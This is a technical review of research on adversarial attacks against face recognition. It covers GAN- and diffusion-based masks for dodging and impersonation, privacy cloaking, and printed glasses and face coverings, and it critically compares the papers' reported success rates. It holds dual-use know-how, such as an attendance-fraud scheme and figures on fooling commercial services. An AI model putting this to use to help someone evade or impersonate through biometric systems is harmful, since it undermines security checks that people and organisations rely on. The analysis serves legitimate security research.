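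Each step uses 32 photographs at once, so a change to the generator has to help across the whole batch. Deb and colleagues ran 200,000 steps on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, so each photograph came up about 13 times. They then tested the generator on LFW. *AdvBiom* adds that the researchers removed 84 people from the training collection who also appeared in the test images, so the generator had to make masks for people it had not been trained on.

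### Using the trained generator

After training, the attacker needs neither the discriminator nor FaceNet. The software prepares the new face as in training and passes it through the generator once to produce the mask. It then adds the mask to the face, setting any value below black to black and any value above white to white. For instance, a mask value of 0.05, a twentieth of the full range, raises a pixel value from 153 to 166.

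In examples from Deb and colleagues, ArcFace gave two celebrities' photographs scores of 0.72 and 0.78 against their enrolled images. Adding the masks lowered the scores to 0.22 and 0.12, below the match threshold of 0.28. In two impersonation examples, masks raised the attackers' scores against their targets from 0.10 to 0.30 and from 0.15 to 0.34.

These are selected examples, but they show that an impersonation can succeed by a narrow margin. The targets' own second photographs scored 0.78 and 0.80 against the same enrolled images, so a threshold of 0.35 would have rejected both impostors and still accepted the targets by a wide margin. The dodging examples succeeded by larger margins, and the one that scored 0.12 would have worked even at a considerably lower threshold.

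In training, the dodging generator learns to lower the similarity score between the altered photograph and the original, but in an attack, the system compares the altered photograph with a different picture of the same person. That comparison should usually be easier to defeat, because two different photographs of one person already score less than 1.

### The semi-white-box setting

The term "semi-whitebox" comes from Xiao and colleagues. They use it, as do Kilany and Mahfouz, when attackers train the generator on the model they want to fool and then no longer need that model.

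The advantage of using a GAN is speed. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN produced 1,000 altered pictures in under 0.01 seconds, whereas the fast gradient sign method took 0.06 seconds and an attack that optimised each picture separately took more than three hours. AdvGAN's time excludes training the generator, so it saves the most time for an attacker with many pictures to alter.

Deb and colleagues use the term "semi-white-box" more loosely, since they train on FaceNet no matter which system they attack. AdvFaces is a semi-white-box attack in the original sense when the target is FaceNet, and 99.67% of its dodging comparisons succeeded there. It is a transfer attack, with FaceNet as the surrogate, when the target is ArcFace, SphereFace or either of two commercial matchers.

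This distinction also explains a difference between versions of the paper. In the 2019 preprint, Deb and colleagues count FaceNet among five matchers that AdvFaces could fool. The abstract of the version published by the International Joint Conference on Biometrics refers to "four black-box" matchers. They kept the success rates there, 97.22% for dodging and 24.30% for impersonation, and added that these apply at a false accept rate of 0.1%. These are the best results among the four matchers, with the dodging rate measured against SphereFace and the impersonation rate against ArcFace. *AdvBiom* repeats the whole table of results unchanged. It gives ArcFace's threshold as 0.28 in the experiments but as 0.36 under some illustrations of other attacks, for the same false accept rate, so the scores under those illustrations don't reliably show which attacks succeeded.

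An attacker who can't see inside the target can also try to copy it. Xiao and colleagues sent pictures to a classifier, trained their own network to give the same outputs, and used this copy to train the generator. Copies trained only on ordinary pictures often worked poorly. The attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against one classifier of handwritten digits and 10.3% of the time against a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then alternated between training the generator and updating the copy with the target's answers to the generator's latest pictures, which raised the rates to 93.4% and 78.5%. Adapting this method to faces would probably take more comparisons than most commercial matchers allow.

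### A3GN, a generator for one target

*Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (Song, Wu and Yang, 2018) replaced class probabilities with similarity scores a year before AdvFaces did. Its system, A3GN, only performs impersonation. An encoder network compresses a photograph of the target into seven numbers. The generator combines these numbers with the attacker's photograph and produces a complete new face.

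An ordinary discriminator checks whether the new face looks real, and a fixed face recognition network checks whether it resembles the target. To keep the attacker's appearance, Song and colleagues use a second generator to recover the original photograph from the new face, and penalise differences between the recovered photograph and the original. Deb and colleagues could not reproduce this part. In the version of A3GN they built for comparison, they measured the difference between the original and the new face directly.

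| | A3GN | AdvFaces |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's output | A complete face | A mask to add to the photograph |
| Kind of attack | Impersonation | Dodging or impersonation, with a separate generator for each |
| Photographs of the target | Seven for training | One when making the attack image |
| Targets for each trained generator | One | Any |
| What limits the change | Recovering the original from the result | A penalty on large masks |

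Deb and colleagues state that A3GN needs at least five photographs of the target for both training and use. Song and colleagues trained it with seven, but seem to have encoded only one other photograph to generate the faces in their tests. Each generator works for only one target, which is a more important restriction, and Song and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

When A3GN had full access to ArcFace, 98.92% of the new faces matched a photograph of the target that the generator had not used, scoring above the threshold of 0.45 set by Song and colleagues. The average score against the target rose from 0.022 to 0.546. But only about 5% of the new faces had an SSIM above 0.9 with the originals, and Song and colleagues noticed that the faces had begun to look slightly like the target.

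The faces transferred poorly to other networks. A generator trained with ArcFace raised the average score against the target by 0.110 on SphereFace, 0.082 on a network trained with softmax and 0.297 on MobileFaceNet. On SphereFace, the new faces still scored 0.59 on average against the attackers' original photographs. The network would usually have recognised the attacker, so the change failed to hide the attacker's identity as well as to impersonate the target.

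### Training without one of the losses

Deb and colleagues trained three more versions of AdvFaces, leaving out one loss each time. Without the GAN loss, the faces had visible flaws. Without the perturbation loss, nothing limited the size of the mask, and image quality suffered. Without the identity loss, the faces no longer fooled the matchers. This last result follows almost directly from the design, because a blank mask best minimizes the other two losses.

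They conclude that every component is necessary, but they support this with pictures of two faces and give no success rates or SSIM values for the reduced versions. The pictures cannot show how much each loss contributes. For example, the perturbation loss and the GAN loss both keep the altered photograph close to the original, so a different ε or λₚ might partly compensate for removing the discriminator.

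Xiao and colleagues report results for AdvGAN on handwritten digits. With the same limit on the largest change to any pixel, the full system succeeded 98.3% of the time and a version without the discriminator 91.1%. A third version, which also lacked the discriminator, penalized the perturbation's total size even when it was small, instead of bounding it, and succeeded 86.2% of the time. So the discriminator seems to have improved the attack's success rate as well as the appearance of the pictures. It is unknown whether this holds for faces, because the target in the digit tests was a ten-class classifier that took part in the training.

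### Where the mask is strongest

To see what the generator had learned, Deb and colleagues marked the pixels where the mask's value exceeded 0.40, or 40% of the full brightness range. These pixels lay around the eyebrows, eyeballs and nose. The researchers took this as evidence that AdvFaces changes only the regions a matcher relies on, and attributed this restriction to the perturbation loss.

The loss alone is unlikely to do that. Like the L2 limit in a gradient attack, it favours changes in proportion to each pixel's sensitivity, so if the matcher is sensitive around the eyes, the mask should be strong there and weaker, but not zero, elsewhere. The threshold of 0.40 also hides most of a mask, so the map shows where the mask is strongest but not how far it extends. In a mask of L2 size 3, at most 56 of the 76,800 values can reach 0.40, so either the marked areas were tiny, the masks were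 much larger than ε, or the researchers rescaled them for display.

Song and colleagues used a different design, and ArcFace instead of FaceNet. They also found that the noses and eyes of their generated faces changed most, and suggest that face networks rely more on these features than on the mouth or the outline of the face. Both observations come from looking at examples.

If different matchers depended on the same features, that would help explain why masks made with FaceNet also work on ArcFace. *AdvBiom* compares the two networks' embeddings of 1,456 photographs of ten people, finds similar patterns of correlation between faces, and infers that the networks rely on similar regions. The correlations don't establish this, because any two accurate face networks will place photographs of the same person close together, whichever parts of the face they use. Yang and colleagues, who examined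 the regions directly, found that networks differed in the parts they relied on most.

In a two-dimensional map of the same embeddings, each person's photographs with dodging masks form a new cluster instead of scattering. Two altered photographs of the same person might therefore still match each other, but *AdvBiom* doesn't test this, and two-dimensional maps of embeddings can distort distances.

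### How ε affects success and likeness

A larger ε lets the generator make larger changes before the penalty begins. Deb and colleagues trained impersonation generators with different values of ε and found that a larger ε raised the success rate and lowered SSIM. They chose ε = 8 as a compromise. If the mask is large enough, the altered photograph may contain facial features of both the attacker and the target, so a person comparing it with the attacker could become suspicious.

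An attacker cannot change the limit ε for a single photograph without retraining the generator, because ε is used only during training. With PGD, the attacker can set a different limit for each image.

The dodging images had an average SSIM of 0.95 with the originals, and the impersonation images averaged 0.92. The larger ε used for impersonation would be expected to lower the SSIM, but the two generators also had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mask size. Deb and colleagues show the trade-off only for impersonation, though an ε below 3 might have been enough for dodging with many faces.

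## What have later generators changed?

Deb and colleagues trained AdvFaces against a single face network, and its impersonation masks usually failed on other networks. Kilany and Mahfouz note that recent research has concentrated on this transfer problem. Researchers have also tried to make later generators faster, to use one mask for all of a person's photographs, and to avoid visible noise by redrawing the face.

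### Training against several networks

*AdvFaceGAN*, published in 2025, keeps the additive mask but trains its generator against eight face networks at once. It takes the idea of using varied surrogates from M3D, an earlier attack that trains a generator against two surrogate models while pushing them to disagree as much as possible. *AdvFaceGAN* keeps its eight networks fixed and relies on the differences in their architectures and training losses, without measuring disagreement.

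The generator's loss has five parts:

L = L_GAN + λₚ L_perturbation + λᵢ (L_target + η L_source) + λₛ L_structure

The GAN and perturbation losses serve the same purposes as in AdvFaces, but this discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, which makes training more stable. L_target falls as the altered photograph's embeddings approach the target's, and L_source falls as they approach those of the person in the original photograph. L_structure adds a penalty only when the SSIM between the altered and original photographs drops below 0.92.

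*AdvFaceGAN* includes L_source, which ordinary impersonation doesn't need, for a fraud involving two people. An employee adds a photograph to their own record in an attendance system so that an accomplice can pass as them. The photograph has to match the accomplice, but it also has to match the employee, because the system compares it with the employee's old photographs. The accomplice can then show the camera an unaltered face, so checks for masks or replayed videos don't detect the fraud.

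In a test on a FaceNet model, adding L_source lowered the average score against the target only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53, and raised the score against the original person from 0.39 to 0.48. The share of photographs that matched both people rose from 30.4% to 42.3%.

*AdvFaceGAN* measured the value of extra surrogates by testing masks on MobileFace, which was not used in training. A generator trained against FaceNet alone succeeded in 69.5% of attempts, and adding three networks raised this to 91.4%. Four more networks added less than one percentage point, and only after longer training. The paper attributes the first improvement to the three networks' different training losses. But adding them also introduced a new architecture and quadrupled the number of surrogates, and the test can't separate these effects.

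The main comparison used ten attackers and 100 targets from LFW, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. AdvFaceGAN succeeded in 99.2% of attempts against MobileFace, 83.5% against SphereFace and 94.4% against CosFace. It is unclear how much this improves on AdvFaces, because the paper reports two sets of results for AdvFaces. One table lists it at 95.6% against MobileFace and 73.9% against CosFace, while others list it at 89.1% and 91.0%. The results for AdvFaces and TIP-IM, a gradient attack, seem to be swapped in the first table, since the figures in the other tables fit the reported similarity scores better. If so, AdvFaceGAN improved on AdvFaces by ten percentage points against MobileFace but only three against CosFace.

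The gain is much larger on commercial services. The table shows how often each attack impersonated the target at the services' recommended thresholds for a 0.01% false accept rate.

| Attack | Aliyun | Tencent | Face++ | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps with momentum | 36.7% | 51.2% | 67.2% | 0.90 |
| Sibling-Attack | 82.0% | 85.2% | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| AdvFaces | 21.6% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 0.92 |
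| AdvFaceGAN | 79.3% | 76.5% | 89.8% | 0.94 |

Sibling-Attack is a gradient method that also uses a network trained to recognise facial attributes. It beat AdvFaceGAN on all three services, but its pictures were visibly noisy and each took 114 seconds to make. When the photograph had to match both people, AdvFaceGAN did better, succeeding 58–68% of the time compared with 17–52% for Sibling-Attack. The two gradient methods in the table used only ArcFace as their face recognition surrogate, whereas AdvFaceGAN trained on eight networks, so some of AdvFaceGAN's advantage over the momentum attack may come from the surrogates rather than the generator.

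Training AdvFaceGAN took about five and a half days, compared with half a day for AdvFaces on the same laptop. The trained generator takes 0.25 seconds per image. It tends to fail when the two people differ in gender or skin tone.

### A generator without a discriminator

Hussain, Huster and colleagues (2022), in *ReFace*, trained a network that outputs a dodging perturbation in a single pass, as AdvFaces does, but they left out the discriminator. Training maximises

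d(F(x′), F(x)) − λ · LPIPS(x′, x), where x′ = x + ε · tanh(N(x))

F gives a photograph's embedding, d is the cosine distance between two embeddings, and N is the network being trained. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing the activity they produce inside a network trained on ordinary images. The tanh function keeps every output between −1 and 1, so no value can change by more than ε. This is a strict limit, unlike the penalty in AdvFaces. In the main tests, ε was 0.03, or just under 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

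The U-net, a standard design, shrinks a picture in stages, enlarges it again, and passes detail directly from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. Its perturbations were much weaker than those of a 30-step PGD attack, even on the photographs it had trained on, so the network was too limited to learn the task. Hussain and colleagues replaced its single layers with groups of layers, which made its perturbations nearly as strong as PGD's.

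The trained network takes about 0.003 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 3.73 seconds for PGD. Hussain and colleagues claim a speed-up of 10,000 times, but these timings give about 1,300, and their timings on an ordinary processor give about 6,400. At the same ε, the network's perturbations also transferred better than PGD's, probably because a network trained on many faces has to learn changes that work generally, while PGD fits each pattern to one photograph.

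Additional surrogates helped here too, even when they were nearly identical. One generator trained against a single ResNet, and another against six that differed only in their random initialization. The researchers tested both on a network with a different architecture, which ranked the right person first in 78.5% of searches on clean photographs. The first generator lowered this to 43.5% and the second to 5.3%.

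A generator trained on ten surrogate models also worked against commercial services at their default thresholds. Amazon's service recognised 91.0% of genuine pairs before the attack and 30.2% after it. Microsoft's rate fell from 83.0% to 2.1%.

ReFace shows that a generator can fool face recognition without a discriminator if it is trained against face networks and has enough capacity to learn from them. A discriminator's main purpose is to make the result look real, and ReFace offers weaker evidence that a generator can do this without one. Hussain and colleagues didn't train a version with a discriminator for comparison or ask people whether they noticed the changes. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a discriminator also improved the success rate.

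### One mask for all of a person's photographs

Zhong and Deng computed a single mask for each person with repeated gradient steps. In *AdvCloak*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to produce the mask in one pass. A user could download the generator and make the mask without uploading any photographs.

Training has two stages. In the first, the generator learns to make a separate mask for each of 50,000 photographs. In the second, it receives 16 photographs of one person at a time, makes a mask from each, and averages them:

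Δ = [G(x₁) + G(x₂) + … + G(xₙ)] / n

The program adds Δ to all n photographs. The discriminator checks that they all look real, and a face network checks that their embeddings have all moved away from the person's usual ones. A mask that works only on the photograph it was made from therefore scores poorly.

Each of 500 people supplied ten photographs to make the mask and five new ones to test it. Liu and colleagues searched for each person in a gallery with 10,000 photographs of strangers and counted the mask as successful when the system failed to rank the right person first. They scaled all the shared masks to the same L2 size and averaged the results over six target networks.

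| Method | Success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One mask for everybody | 27.6% | none after training |
| Zhong and Deng's gradient method | 71.2% | 2.81 s per person |
| AdvFaces masks, averaged | 73.4% | 0.05 s per person |
| AdvCloak | 79.8% | 0.05 s per person |
| AdvFaces, a new mask for each photograph | 88.1% | 0.01 s per photograph |

Averaging a person's AdvFaces masks was enough to beat the gradient method, and the special training added about six points. AdvCloak's advantage over the gradient method was greatest on unfamiliar architectures. Against an Inception-ResNet, AdvCloak scored 79.0% and the gradient method 56.8%. The gradient method did slightly better (83.0% to 81.1%) against another network that, like the surrogate, was trained with ArcFace.

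A shared mask saves little time when a separate one takes a hundredth of a second to make, and it lowers protection by eight points. It may still suit a phone app that has to process thousands of pictures. Sharing also creates a weakness, because anyone who obtains the same photograph with and without the mask can recover most of the mask by subtracting one version from the other.

### Why generators began to redraw the face

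An additive mask strong enough to fool unfamiliar networks often shows up as speckles or ghostly outlines, especially on smooth skin. One way to avoid this is a larger change that looks like part of the face. Viewers may notice faint coloured speckles on a cheek but accept eye shadow or a slightly wider jaw.

Adv-Makeup, the first of the later generators, uses a GAN to paint an adversarial pattern around the eyes. When *AdvFaceGAN* retested it, the pictures had an SSIM of 0.97, but only 20–37% of impersonations succeeded on unfamiliar networks. The pattern covers only a small area, and each new target takes about 12 hours of training.

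Redrawing the whole face gives an attack so much freedom that it can erase the original person's identity. When *AdvFaceGAN* removed the limits on the mask's size and structure, the generator replaced the attacker's face with the target's. An attack that redraws faces therefore needs another way to keep the original person recognisable.

### How a diffusion model redraws a face

Recent attacks use diffusion models, the type of generator behind many text-to-image tools. During training, a program mixes random noise into real pictures, and the network learns to predict the noise. To create a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the noise it predicts at each of dozens of steps, until a clear image remains. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones fill in the detail. A text description can guide every step.

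To save computation, most of these models work on a compressed version of the picture. If z is one number in that version, n the noise and α the share of the original signal that remains, measured as a squared weight, the noisy value is

z_noisy = √α · z + √(1 − α) · n

The network predicts the noise as n̂, and the program solves the same equation for z:

ẑ = [z_noisy − √(1 − α) · n̂] / √α

Suppose z is 0.6, n is 0.5 and α is 0.64. The two weights are then 0.8 and 0.6, and the noisy value is 0.78. If the network correctly predicts the noise as 0.5, the program recovers 0.6. If it predicts 0.4, the program gets 0.675, which decodes to a slightly different picture. An attacker can therefore redraw a face by training the network to predict slightly different noise.

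Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *ADV-TGD*, do this with the open model Stable Diffusion 2.1. They leave the model unchanged and train a small add-on for each pair of attacker and target. The program compresses the attacker's photograph, adds a fixed amount of noise and removes it in one step. It restores the original outside the face, decodes the picture and passes it to three face networks. It then adjusts the add-on to lower an identity loss, and repeats the cycle 65 times:

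L_identity = mean of max(τ + m − s, 0)

The loss for each network is max(0, τ + m − s), where s is the network's similarity score between the new picture and the target, τ is its threshold and m is a small safety margin. With a threshold of 0.25 and a margin of 0.05, a score of 0.10 gives a loss of 0.20, and any score of 0.30 or more gives zero. The attack therefore stops trying to raise a network's score once it exceeds the threshold by the margin. Another term moves the embedding along the line from attacker to target, and a third penalises any remaining resemblance to the attacker. Late in the process, a written description of the target's features also guides the picture.

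*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the attack with ordinary photo editing. A user might ask for glasses, lipstick or pink hair, and the program returns an edited portrait that face recognition matches to somebody else. It uses FLUX.1, a newer model that follows a nearly straight path from noise to picture. The program first runs the photograph backwards into noise and records the path. It then rebuilds the picture in 25 steps, following the user's text where an edit is wanted and the recorded path elsewhere. During the last five steps, it adjusts the compressed picture directly to lower the identity loss, making smaller changes when the face starts to look distorted.

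### What the diffusion attacks achieved

All the tests measured impersonation of four or five chosen targets at a false accept rate of 1%. Each attack used three of the four networks IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace as surrogates and then tried to fool the fourth. The table also includes *DiffAttack* (2026), by Ahmadieh and Karimian, a version of Adv-TGD that edits the whole image instead of only the face. The typical change is the root-mean-square change per value on a scale of 0 to 255, calculated from the papers' signal-to-noise figures.

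| | Adv-TGD | DiffAttack | Flux-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 from CelebA-HQ, 1,000 from FFHQ | 1,000 from CelebA-HQ, 1,000 from FFHQ | 1,000 from CelebA-HQ, 332 from LADN |
| Average success rate | 85.9% | 84.9% | 86.5% on CelebA-HQ, 75.6% on LADN |
| Success rate against FaceNet | 63.4% | 62.6% | 62.9% on CelebA-HQ, 49.3% on LADN |
| Matches without any attack | 4.3% | 4.3% | 10.4% on CelebA-HQ, 2.8% on LADN |
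| SSIM | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.826 |
| Typical change | about 10 | about 15 | about 15 |

CelebA-HQ and FFHQ contain high-quality portraits, and LADN contains faces with and without makeup. FaceNet resisted all three attacks best, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer poorly to and from it.

The DiffAttack results don't count as independent confirmation. All eight of its success rates are 98.8% of the corresponding Adv-TGD rates, to within rounding, and separate experiments are unlikely to produce such a constant ratio. The rates also don't fit the stated number of photographs, because a success rate of 87.72% on 1,000 pairs would mean 877.2 successes.

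Ahmadieh and Karimian's two papers also disagree about whether to edit the whole image. DiffAttack argues that confining the edit to the face leaves unnatural halos around it. In Adv-TGD, editing the whole image badly distorted the background and lowered the success rate against IR152 from 91.0% to 88.5%.

The Adv-TGD and Flux-Guard papers also test their attacks on commercial services, but the results are hard to interpret because neither paper converts the scores into a success rate. Ahmadieh and Karimian sent 100 pairs from each collection to Face++ and plotted the spread of the scores. Wang and colleagues plotted average scores from Face++ and Aliyun, which were higher for Flux-Guard than for rival methods. An average doesn't show how many pictures would pass. For example, scores of 90 and 50 average 70, which is above the Face++ threshold of 69.1 for a false accept rate of 0.01%, but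 only one of the two pictures would pass.

### Is a redrawn face still a small change?

Adv-TGD's photographs are closer to the originals than AdvFaceGAN's by SSIM (0.98 compared with 0.94), but Ahmadieh and Karimian measure the whole photograph, including the unaltered background, which raises the score. *AdvFaceGAN* measures only a tight face crop. The typical change in Adv-TGD is larger, at 10 levels compared with about 6, and most of it must fall on the face.

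The kind of change matters more than its size. Ahmadieh and Karimian report that their program reshapes the jawline and eyes and alters the skin until they match the target's, mainly by changing broad shapes and shading rather than adding fine noise. This makes the picture look natural, but it also changes the features people use to recognise one another. The penalty on resemblance to the attacker increases these changes.

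Neither Adv-TGD nor DiffAttack includes a test in which people identified the faces. If viewers thought the new face looked like the target, the network's result would agree with theirs, and the picture would be closer to a deepfake than to an adversarial image. SSIM can't replace such a test, because a picture can keep its pose, lighting and background while the person in it changes. Flux-Guard is even harder to judge, because some of its changes are edits that the user asked for.

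Redrawing is also slow. Adv-TGD takes 88 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, while AdvFaceGAN takes a quarter of a second on a laptop. The add-on works for only one pair of people, so the attacker has to start again for every new target or photograph.

The success rates also depend on a loose threshold. At a false accept rate of 1%, a system accepts ten times as many strangers as at the 0.1% used for AdvFaces, and a hundred times as many as the latest NIST guidelines permit. In the Flux-Guard test on CelebA-HQ, MobileFace matched 23.1% of the unaltered photographs to the chosen targets, so nearly a quarter of the attempts against that network would have succeeded without any change to the photograph.

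A retest of DiffAM, an earlier diffusion attack that adds makeup, suggests how much a stricter test can lower an attack's success rate. DiffAM's success rate averages about 75% in both the Adv-TGD and Flux-Guard comparisons. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, *AdvFaceGAN* measured 65.6% against MobileFace, 52.4% against SphereFace and 38.2% against CosFace. On commercial services, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, DiffAM succeeded in 14.1% of attempts on Face++, 11.5% on Tencent and none on Aliyun. The photographs and networks also differed between the tests, so the threshold explains only part of the drop. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for Adv-TGD or Flux-Guard.

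### The same technique as privacy protection

AdvCloak, Flux-Guard and DiffAM present their methods as ways for people to hide from unwanted face recognition. Adv-TGD also opens with concerns about surveillance, but describes its method as an impersonation attack. The two uses involve the same computation but differ in who alters the photograph and what counts as success.

Dodging means hiding from a system, but Flux-Guard's success rate of 86.5% measures impersonation. It counts a photograph as protected if it matches the chosen target, even if it still matches the user. The identification test by Wang and colleagues is more informative because the gallery held another photograph of each user alongside the four targets. The target ranked first in 58.5% of searches. In the rest, someone else ranked first, possibly the user.

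The same loose threshold that raises impersonation rates also makes hiding harder. When used for privacy, impersonation can attach the user's photographs to the name of a real person who never agreed to it. AdvCloak avoids this by only moving the photographs away from the user's own embeddings.

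## Can a generated pattern be worn in front of a camera?

AdvCloak and Flux-Guard protect only photographs that the user can alter before a recognition system gets them. Someone walking past a surveillance camera can only change what the camera sees. Unlike an additive mask, a worn pattern covers only part of the face, so its changes have to be much stronger. It also has to work despite colour changes from printing and variations in pose, lighting and distance to the camera.

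### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, put their pattern on a pair of glasses. They computed it with gradient steps but allowed only the pixels inside the outline of the frames to change. For a set of photographs x of the wearer, they looked for the pattern p that minimises

sum of ℓ(x + p, t) + κ₁ · TV(p) + κ₂ · NPS(p)

Here ℓ is the classifier's error for the target t, as in AdvGAN, and κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms. Using several photographs makes the pattern less dependent on one pose or expression. TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It favours smooth areas of colour, which a camera captures more reliably than fine speckles.

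The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours the printer can't produce. For each pixel, it multiplies the distances between the pixel's colour and each printable colour, so a printable colour scores zero. If a printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.7, a pixel of 0.7 would score 0 and a pixel of 0.4 would score 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes how the researchers printed the pattern, cut it out and fixed it to ordinary glasses. One of them, Lujo Bauer, wore such frames to impersonate the actress Milla Jovovich, according to Vakhshiteh and colleagues. The attack used full knowledge of the network. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Deep-Learning-Based Face Recognition Systems Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists its success rates as 97.22% for dodging and 75% for impersonation,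 but only three people wore the frames, and the system could recognize only ten people.

*Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), by the same researchers, designs the frames with a GAN trained on many pictures of real glasses. The discriminator compares the generator's frames with real ones, whereas the discriminator in AdvFaces judges the whole photograph. The face recognition network supplies the other part of the training signal, as in AdvFaces. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that these frames no longer depend on a particular attacker's face.

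### Training for changing conditions

A pattern that works on a frontal photograph may fail when the wearer turns their head. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which tries the pattern under many random conditions during training and improves its average result. For dodging, the program minimises

mean of s(R(p, x), r)

R draws the pattern p on a face photograph x under randomly chosen conditions, and s is the similarity score between the resulting image and the enrolled image r. The mean is over both the photographs and the conditions.

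In an invented example, a system recognises the wearer when their score is above a threshold of 0.28. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 from the front but only to 0.55 with the head turned, while pattern B lowers it to 0.20 and 0.24. Training on frontal photographs alone would favour A. Averaging the scores from both poses would favour B (0.22 against 0.30), which stays below the threshold in both. But a third pattern with scores of 0.02 and 0.40 would average 0.21 and be preferred to B, even though the system would recognise the wearer whenever they turned their head.

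The method's success depends on how closely the simulated conditions match the real ones. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) fitted a three-dimensional model to each photograph so that the pattern on a face covering followed the shape of the face. They then shifted and rotated the pattern at random, varied its brightness and contrast, and added noise.

### Why face-like patterns transfer better

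Strong changes in a small area easily overfit the surrogate model. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), Xiao, Gao and colleagues (not the AdvGAN group) varied the limit on how much each pixel in the frame area could change. Transfer improved as the limit rose to about 40 on the 0 to 255 scale, then got worse.

They therefore restricted the pattern to faces generated by StyleGAN2, a published GAN already trained on portraits. The program cuts the area covered by the frames out of a generated face and pastes it onto the attacker's photograph. It then uses the surrogate to score the result against the target, and follows the gradient back through the generator to adjust the generator's input numbers while keeping the generator fixed. The pattern contains features such as eyebrows, to which different face networks should respond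 more similarly than they do to noise.

A test with a different generator supports this explanation. Xiao and colleagues repeated the attack with a StyleGAN2 trained on pictures of cars. Its patterns fooled ArcFace, the surrogate, in 98.5% of attempts, but fooled CosFace in only 9.5% and FaceNet in 10.8%. The face-like patterns from the generator trained on faces transferred much better, fooling CosFace in 58.3% of attempts and FaceNet in 46.3%, along with ArcFace in 100%.

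The table gives impersonation rates for 400 pairs of portraits, with patterns pasted in digitally and, except in the first row, computed on ArcFace.

| Pattern in the frame area | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own features, pasted in | 37.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 9.0% |
| Gradient steps from the attacker's photograph | 36.8% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Gradient steps from the target's photograph | 49.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 7.5% |
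| Face-like pattern | 58.3% | 46.3% | 34.3% | 17.0% |

Pasting in the target's features worked at least as well as gradient steps that started from the attacker's photograph. The advantage of face-like patterns depended on the surrogate. When Xiao and colleagues used FaceNet as the surrogate, gradient steps that started from the target's photograph did better than face-like patterns against both ArcFace (30.0% compared with 27.5%) and CosFace (33.0% compared with 24.5%).

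In a physical test by Xiao and colleagues, one volunteer wore printed frames for three targets while a camera filmed him from the front. They took 100 video frames at random and compared them with the targets on two networks. The face-like patterns scored higher than the gradient patterns in five of six comparisons, with averages between 0.12 and 0.33. The paper gives no success rates or thresholds for this test, so it is unclear whether any of the impersonations would have passed.

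### Glasses and forehead stickers from a GAN

Hwang and colleagues adapted AdvFaces to produce patterns that people can wear. Their generator takes a picture of a pair of glasses and adds a perturbation to the frames. For impersonation, it also alters a photograph of the target's face, and the attacker wears a small circle cut from that photograph on the forehead, along with the glasses.

In the physical tests, ten people wore cardboard glasses in front of a 1080p webcam for ten seconds and were free to turn their heads. An attack counted as successful if the system gave the wrong name, or the target's name for impersonation, in three consecutive images.

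| | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, database of 10 people | 24.18% | 39.94% |
| Dodging, database of 22 people | 57.99% | 81.77% |
| Impersonation, database of 22 people | 46.78% | 63.85% |

(For digital impersonation, the paper also prints 48.78%, but the individual results average 46.78%.)

Surprisingly, the attacks worked better after printing, most likely because a digital attack had only one image, while a wearer had ten seconds to produce three consecutive errors. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that turning the head makes misidentification more likely. That could happen with ordinary glasses too, but they report no test with plain frames. They also report no test with an unaltered photograph of the target on the forehead. The face detector may sometimes have picked out the face on the sticker, so it is unclear how much the generator contributed to the impersonation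 rate.

The digital dodging rate varied from 0% for two people to 100% for six. A dodge counted only if the system identified the wearer as somebody else, not if it simply failed to recognise them. This may explain why dodging was easier with 22 people in the database than with ten, since there were more people the wearer could be mistaken for. Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger databases are more vulnerable, but their digital attack succeeded only 52.02% of the time against a database of 3,000 LFW images. That test used different faces, so it doesn't settle whether database size matters either.

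Hwang and colleagues call the attack black-box, although they used FaceNet both in training and as the main target. The main success rates therefore don't measure how well the attack works on an unfamiliar network. They also acknowledge that anyone supervising the system would easily notice the impersonation stickers.

### Patterned face coverings

A face covering has a larger area to print on than glasses, and wearing one attracted no attention during the COVID-19 pandemic. Zolfi and colleagues computed a single dodging pattern for any wearer, using gradient steps rather than a GAN. They trained it on 500 photographs of 100 people, then printed it on paper and on a white fabric covering.

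Fifteen men and fifteen women walked along a corridor seven times, past one network camera. The recognition system used the same ArcFace network that was used in training, with a threshold of 0.38 for a false accept rate of 1%. Some of the enrolled embeddings came from photographs of each person with an ordinary covering added digitally, which made the system harder to fool.

| What the participant wore | Video frames in which the system recognised them |
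|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Blue disposable covering | 53.04% |
| Covering with random colours | 54.76% |
| Covering printed with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Covering printed with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

This experiment is much more informative than the tests of glasses because it also tested ordinary coverings and coverings printed with somebody else's face. Wearing any covering lowered recognition by about 20 percentage points, and adding the printed face lowered it by about 24 more. The computed pattern lowered it further by a similar amount. The slightly weaker result on fabric is consistent with the researchers' observation that the printer reproduced colours less accurately on that material.

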